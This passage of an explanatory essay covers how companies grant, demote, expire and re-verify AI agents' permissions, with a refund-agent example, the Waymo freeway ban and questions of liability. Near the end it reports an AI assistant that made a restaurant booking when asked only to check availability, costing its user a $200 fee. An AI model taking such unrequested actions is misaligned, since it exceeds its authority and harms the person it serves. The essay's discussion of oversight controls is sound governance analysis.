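A loss of oversight should also count as a change. If the employee who checks a sample of the refunds leaves, the agent's errors will last longer, even though the agent is no riskier than before. Infosecurity Magazine's *OWASP Introduces Agentic AI Security Maturity Framework* describes a software security organization's guidance that a company whose oversight is too weak for its agent should either add controls or reduce the agent's permissions until the existing controls are enough.

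*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* points out that a permission can become outdated even if the agent's software stays the same. A coding agent that moves from testing a program to releasing it has the same model and tools, but its next mistake will affect customers. A company that watched only for new software versions would miss this change, while one that reacted to every changed file would suspend the agent each time it saved a harmless note.

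The paper proposes listing, when a permission is granted, the kinds of change that would leave it in force. Any other change would suspend the permission. The paper reports no experiments, so nobody yet knows how often these suspensions would interrupt harmless work.

### Automatic demotion, manual promotion

Several designs make a permission easier to lose than to gain. The Agentic Trust Framework ranks agents from Intern to Principal. Any significant incident automatically demotes an agent, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Every RSAC Keynote Asked the Same Five Questions*, but promotion requires a person to sign off.

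The argument for this asymmetry is that the two mistakes have different costs. Suppose the refund agent pays 20 refunds of $50 a day and its error rate jumps to 10%. The company loses $100 a day until someone acts. Having an employee approve every refund costs $20 a day, at $1 a check. Pausing the agent therefore pays for itself even if only one alarm in five is real, and software can do it when no employee is working.

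Demoting an agent after a few errors risks false alarms. Suppose an employee checks ten refunds a day, and the company demotes the agent whenever the employee finds two errors within three days. Even an agent that still meets the 1% standard has about a 41% chance of being demoted at least once in a 30-day month. If it then had to repeat the test of 473 refunds, each false alarm would cost $473 in checks and take 24 days.

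Automatic demotion should therefore begin by pausing the agent's permission, and someone should look into the cause within a day. If the alarm was false, the agent gets its permission back immediately and the company has lost about $20. The agent should have to retake the full test only if the problem is confirmed.

According to an unsigned summary of the framework by Agentic Trust, an agent drops one level after three minor incidents in an evaluation period. A fixed count like this penalizes busy agents. An agent that causes one minor incident per 1,000 actions will average 0.1 incidents over 100 actions and ten over 10,000. The company should instead use the rate of incidents per action.

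Outsiders can also exploit a carelessly chosen trigger for reducing permissions. If every disputed refund counted as an error, a few customers could get the agent's permissions reduced by disputing refunds it had handled correctly. Shajari advises weighing how severe a problem is, whether it persists, and whether more than one source confirms it. One odd decision is weak evidence of a problem, but a single violation can justify acting immediately if it is severe and credible.

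Pausing an agent is also unsafe for some kinds of work. If an agent disconnects infected computers at night, taking away its permission could let an attack spread until morning. Before the company makes that demotion automatic, it needs a person on call who can take over.

### Permissions that expire

An expiry date guards against changes that no trigger detected. When the 30 days end, the refund agent goes back to proposing refunds for approval until the manager renews its permission.

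If employees have checked ten refunds a day over the month, the manager will have 300 recent results to read. The manager can renew the permission for another month on the same terms if there are no errors, but an error would justify renewing it only with a smaller budget. The company should also run new planted cases before each renewal.

A shorter term isn't always safer. With a one-week term, the manager would have only 70 results to review at each renewal, and even if none contained an error, the true error rate could still be about 4%. The manager would probably also start renewing without reading the results, so the expiry date would no longer provide any protection.

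### Valid evidence that no longer applies

Shajari's system, assurance-conditioned authorization, ties each permission to the evidence that justified it. It works as follows:

1. The owner sets a ceiling that the agent can never exceed.
2. Each piece of evidence, such as a test report, comes with the conditions under which it holds.
3. The system counts a piece of evidence only if it is both valid (genuine and unexpired) and applicable to the current situation.
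4. The owner's policy turns whatever the remaining evidence supports into the agent's current authority.
5. When something changes, the system rechecks only the evidence that depends on it.

Shajari's most useful distinction is between valid and applicable evidence. In the main example, testers have evaluated a trading agent in markets with low volatility and plenty of buyers and sellers when a severe disruption hits. The agent hasn't changed and the test report is still valid, but it doesn't apply because it doesn't cover these conditions. Under one investor's policy, the agent can now place only simulated orders of less than $1,000, with human approval. Another investor could set a different policy for the same evidence.

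The refund company could do the same with its 473 checked refunds. If they all involved one courier, they remain good evidence about that courier's parcels after the company hires a second. The agent would keep its permission for the first courier's parcels and would need approval for the second's.

Shajari also deals with actions already under way. The system gives each state of an agent's authority a number, called an epoch. Suppose it approves an order under epoch 41 and puts it in a queue. Before the order goes out, the system lowers the agent's trading limit in response to new evidence, and epoch 42 begins. A final check, made before orders reach the broker, rejects the order because it carries the old number. The agent can request approval again, but the order must now meet the lower limit.

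This is a sensible precaution, because otherwise an agent could keep spending under a permission it had lost. But the prototype uses one epoch for all of an agent's authority. If the owner withdrew the agent's permission to borrow, the system would also reject a queued order that needed no borrowing. The checkpoint also cannot recall an order that the broker has already accepted.

Shajari tested the prototype only in scripted trading scenarios with a simulated broker, where it reduced and restored authority as conditions changed, ignored irrelevant changes, and rejected outdated orders. These results show that the mechanism works in one simulated domain, but not that it prevents losses in real markets or other kinds of work. The system also depends on someone recording the right conditions. If nobody had recorded that the trading tests assumed a calm market, the disruption would not have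 changed the agent's authority. Shajari acknowledges that detecting such unlisted changes is an open problem.

### How much of a record survives a new model

Models change quickly. Epoch AI tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 in October 2026 and their successors in November. A new model may be better at the work but have worse judgment, as when GPT-5.5 abstained less reliably than GPT-5. The comparison below covers three ways of treating the old model's record, assuming 20 refunds a day and that the old model had already earned each permission.

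| Approach | Time to regain the $50 permission | Time to regain a $500 permission | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start again | 24 days | 150 days | The agent may never finish before the next update |
| Repeat a fixed test | About a day | About a day | The cases become outdated, and developers may train on them |
| Count old cases at half value | 12 days | 75 days | The discount is a guess |

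Making each new model start again is the safest approach, and it is practical for small refunds. If the model changed every three months, employees would have to approve every $50 refund for about a quarter of that time. But the $500 permission requires about 3,000 clean refunds, which take 150 days. With an update every 90 days, no model would be in use long enough to qualify.

A fixed test is much faster because the company already knows the right answers. It can run the new model on all the refunds that employees have checked, and employees need to read only the cases where the model's decision differs from the verified one. However, the test covers only past fraud. The new model also continues conversations that the old model began, so the test won't show whether it asks customers worse questions. The company should replace some of the cases after each update.

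Discounting treats the old record as weaker evidence instead of throwing it away. If *w* is the weight given to an old case, then

effective cases = new cases + *w* × old cases

If the old model paid 3,000 refunds without an error and the company gives that record a weight of 50%, the new model starts with credit for 1,500 error-free refunds. That credit would support the conclusion that the new model's error rate is at most 0.2% before it had paid any refunds, even if its true rate were 2%. The company should therefore base the weight on how much results changed after earlier updates, and drop the old record if the new results contradict it. Three errors in the first 200 refunds would be enough reason to drop it, because an agent with a 0.2% error rate has less than a 1% chance of making three or more.

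The best policy is probably a mixture. The company can keep the old model in charge, if the developer still offers it, while the new one takes the fixed test and a fresh set of planted cases. The new model can then start with a smaller budget, and the company can count the old model's record as evidence of the new model's skill but not of its judgment. This resembles what Shajari calls selective continuity, in which an agent keeps only the authority that existing evidence still supports.

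### Waymo and the freeways

California's treatment of Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, is a real case of a regulator withdrawing one part of a permission. Fredly's *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers must test with a safety driver and then without one before they can apply to deploy their cars. Light vehicles must complete 50,000 miles at each stage, which provides little evidence about how often they crash. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports a study that put the human rate at 4.06 crashes per million miles. At that rate, a car would have an 82% chance of completing 50,000 miles without a crash, so what happens after deployment matters a great deal.

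On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. On November 11, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in other states too, but its taxis still give more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

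Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reports the ban alongside Waymo's claim that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over 270 million driverless miles. Waymo also says the recent incidents caused no injuries or collisions, and Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, quotes the company calling them "largely isolated".

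The best argument that the ban went too far is that it may put people in more danger. If Waymo's cars are also safer than human drivers on freeways, passengers who switch to human-driven cars face a higher risk.

The DMV argues that the problem kept coming back. Waymo had already paused freeway rides in May, and in June it told federal regulators that its cars had entered closed work zones more than a dozen times. It made changes and began gradually resuming the rides in late July, but its cars continued to enter closed work zones. The lack of injuries is only weakly reassuring, because if each entry had a 5% chance of hurting somebody, there would still be a 54% chance that a dozen entries would hurt nobody.

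The 82% figure is also weaker evidence about freeways than it looks, because Waymo began offering passengers freeway trips in California only in November 2025, so most of the miles were probably on other roads. Waymo's results also vary by city. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports crash rates 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's software and vehicles keep changing, so data from older miles may be a poor guide to how safe today's cars are.

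On this evidence, the ban looks proportionate. A narrower rule that kept the cars out of construction zones would have depended on their ability to recognize a closure, which they lacked. A ban on all driving would also have taken them off city streets, where their record was strong. This conclusion could change if freeway crash rates for Waymo and human drivers showed that the ban was causing more injuries than it prevented.

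California has been harsher with Cruise. A California State Assembly paper notes that the company lost its permits to deploy its cars and to test them without a driver. The DMV suspended the permits in 2023 after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian, and it accused the company of misrepresenting safety information. The harsher treatment makes sense because a misleading safety report casts doubt on everything the company has reported, while trouble with construction zones mainly casts doubt on how a car drives near them.

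To return to freeways, Waymo must show that its cars reliably handle construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Similarly, a demoted refund agent should have to correctly handle new cases like those it got wrong, because a month of easy refunds would not show that the problem had been fixed.

### Who answers when a promoted agent causes loss

Vogel describes an investor who wanted his AI assistant only to look up which restaurants had a table free for dinner. The assistant went ahead and made a booking, and he was charged $200 for cancelling it. When a company's agent makes this kind of mistake, the manager who signed the promotion, the company that deployed the agent and the developer that made it could each blame another.

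Vogel, a former US Justice Department official who heads the AI governance group EqualAI, says that a company sued in California can no longer defend itself by claiming that its AI acted on its own. This doesn't make a company liable for every loss, because the injured person may still have to prove, for example, that the company was careless.

A poor record that the company knew about would probably help to prove that. American courts can already hold employers liable for keeping a worker they knew, or should have known, to be dangerous. An AI agent isn't legally an employee, so this rule may not apply directly, but ordinary negligence law raises a similar question. In 1947, Judge Learned Hand suggested that failing to take a precaution is negligent when

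cost of the precaution < probability of harm × size of the harm

Courts don't apply this mechanically, but it has the same form as the rule for when an agent should escalate. Suppose the refund agent could send one customer's records to another, causing $20,000 of harm, and an employee could prevent this with a check that costs $1. If the company reasonably estimates the chance at one in 100,000, the expected harm is 20 cents and skipping the check is defensible. If the company can see from its logs that this happens once in 1,000 cases, the expected harm is $20 and skipping the check is hard to defend.

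A known record of violations would matter even more under a proposal by Senators Hawley and Murphy, which Vogel says would extend federal anti-hacking law to developers and operators whose agents recklessly cause damage. Recklessness usually means ignoring a known, serious risk, and a manager who renewed an agent's permission after reading about its repeated violations would have known of that risk.

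This could tempt companies not to keep records. The words "should have known" reduce the temptation, because a court can ask why a company that gave an agent access to customers' data never checked what it did. Good records also help a careful company show that its decision was reasonable at the time.

The developer's share of the responsibility depends on what went wrong, and it is large if the developer misdescribed its model or changed it without telling customers. The European Union's revised product liability rules, which cover products sold from December 9, 2026, treat software as a product. They can make its maker liable for defects that injure people or damage their property, including defects introduced by updates under the maker's control. They don't cover a business's purely financial losses, so the refund company would have to rely on its contract with the developer. In a simulated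 crisis that EqualAI ran for executives, the contracts didn't specify who was responsible when an agent made a mistake.

The deployer should normally answer to the customer first, because it chose the agent's permissions and could have set a lower limit. It can then recover money from the developer if their contract allows, so the contract should require notice before any change of model. The manager who signed off on the promotion should answer within the company for whether the evidence met the promotion rule. If the evidence met the rule and the agent still caused a loss, punishing the manager would teach others never to promote an agent, however good its record.
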